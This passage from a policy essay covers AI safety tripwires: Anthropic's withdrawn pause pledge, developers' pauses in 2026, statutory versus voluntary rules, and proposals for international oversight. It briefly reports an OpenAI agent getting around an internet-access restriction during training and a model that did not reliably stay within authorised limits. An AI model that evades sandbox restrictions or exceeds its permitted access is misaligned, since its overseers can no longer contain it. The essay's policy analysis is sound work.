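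If the board accepted the case, or the measurement turned out to be wrong, the company would return to the ordinary rules, perhaps with closer monitoring. Otherwise, the halt would continue and the government would seek the same limits abroad. The second outcome is quite likely. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can produce a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before developers are able to train it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A halt in one country might gain only months, so governments would need to agree beforehand on how the others would respond.

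### Whether companies stop when they said they would

Anthropic adopted its own tripwires in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

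The policy had some success. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company began using these filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, though the uncertain evidence gave other companies and governments little reason to follow.

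Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as well. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

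This is a serious argument, but competition was not a new problem. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's policy already let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment the company could not later abandon.

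Anthropic says it dropped the promise before the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead, had arisen. It replaced the promise with public goals on which it grades itself, regular risk reports, and some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Companies paused some work later in the year. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

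In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters cited a report that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

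These pauses had a commercial cost, so they are evidence that developers will sometimes stop. Most followed an incident, which is much harder to dispute than a borderline test score. A law could therefore treat certain events, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, as tripwires alongside capability measurements. But waiting for incidents means accepting some harm first. OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking skills came closest to a working capability tripwire, and the company released the model with restrictions less than four weeks later. In every case, the company itself chose what to stop and when to resume.

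Companies made further voluntary promises on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those that committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The declaration sets no threshold at which a company must shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

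### Promises and statutes

| | Voluntary tripwire | Statutory tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that choose to adopt it | Every company the law covers |
| Who decides that a model has crossed it | Usually the company | An agency or independent evaluator |
| How it changes | The company publishes a new version | The legislature or agency amends it |
| What happens if a company ignores it | Criticism, perhaps resignations | Fines, court orders, possibly prosecution |
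| Main weakness | The company can drop it when it becomes expensive | Lawmakers may choose the wrong threshold |

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Few legislatures could update a law that quickly, and a measurement of AI research probably needs frequent updates. But a rule that the company can rewrite so often gives outsiders little to rely on. Congress could set in law the parts that should stay constant, such as who decides and how long a halt lasts, and let an agency revise the measurement every year.

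A statute could set what happens when evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed the line, though it wouldn't make the tests any clearer. For example, it could apply the stricter rules until the company shows that the model hasn't crossed it. A statute would also address much of Anthropic's complaint about competition, at least within one country. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. It has promised to publish a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed policies that get stricter as the risk grows.

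### What smaller states can do

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can set conditions on access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members combine their markets and admit only AI companies that accept pre-deployment tests and independent audits. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their commentary, these countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want a common plan ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

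A company that complied for such a large market might well follow the same rules everywhere, because building a separate model for each region would be expensive. It could also hold back products or features from that market, as Apple and Meta did with AI features in the EU in 2024, citing its regulations. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls pursuing this kind of leverage unrealistic and thinks safety advocates in these countries should focus on how AI is used at home.

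The threat of exclusion works best against a company that depends on selling its models abroad. It would do little to sway a laboratory that was automating its research and expected to recover the lost revenue many times over. The coalition could require audits of internal development as a condition of sale, but a company in that position might refuse. Some of these countries, most obviously the Netherlands, could apply more pressure by restricting the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, which would mean moving from product rules to export controls.

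On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, joined the president of the European Commission in signing a more cautious statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories called for compulsory tests before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

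The tripwire for AI research has no provision for that last task, bringing in other governments while one country's halt is still in force. However, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States and China did not sign. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, which cites a Politico interview, Finland's President Alexander Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but would leave its form open so that governments suspicious of the UN don't reject it for that reason alone.

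Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes a narrower proposal that about 400 scientists made in October. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and to keep a register of serious incidents. New frontier models would at first have no connection to outside networks. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

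International institutions usually take years to acquire real powers. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express, notes that UN experts first met to discuss state conduct in cyberspace in 2004, and that the resulting rules are still voluntary. It proposes making a few AI rules binding from the start, including advance notice of large training runs and proof that a developer can suspend a dangerous system. The nuclear record is only slightly more encouraging. The IAEA opened in 1957 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years later, but the treaty's members then had an inspectorate ready to use. That is a good reason to create an AI body before governments agree on what it should forbid.

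### Laws written before they are needed

Political support for strict rules may come suddenly. Wiblin thinks it could be 10 or 100 times greater after a "warning shot", an AI incident alarming enough to change what politicians will accept. This could range from another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but one that also interrupts services ordinary people use, to an AI-caused pandemic or a system that nobody could fully shut down. Wiblin wants people to draft legislation now, while they still have time to think it through.

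Wiblin expects the debate after such an event to be much less careful. Today's proposals try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference for its own sake. Many legislators would be new to the subject and would need a message voters could grasp quickly, which he expects to be "ban superintelligence".

Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later used one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An AI law written that quickly could also target the wrong activities. For example, after an attack by AI agents inside a laboratory, Congress might restrict public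 chatbots, because voters know them, but not training or internal deployment.

Preparation also has risks, because whoever has a bill ready in a crisis has a large advantage. That could be an agency that wants broader surveillance or a company that wants protection from lawsuits. Publishing drafts early and holding hearings on them would give opponents time to find flaws. Separate drafts for different emergencies would also help, since a response to stolen model weights would do little about an engineered virus.

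Congress would do better still to pass a law in advance that takes effect if the crisis occurs. Trump's veto makes that difficult for now, but Wiblin thinks Congress could fund CAISI, the federal testing centre, through a spending or defence bill that a president can't easily refuse. The centre could then hire people to measure how far AI research has been automated. Without them, officials would have to rely on the company's own account of its progress, even under a well-drafted emergency law.
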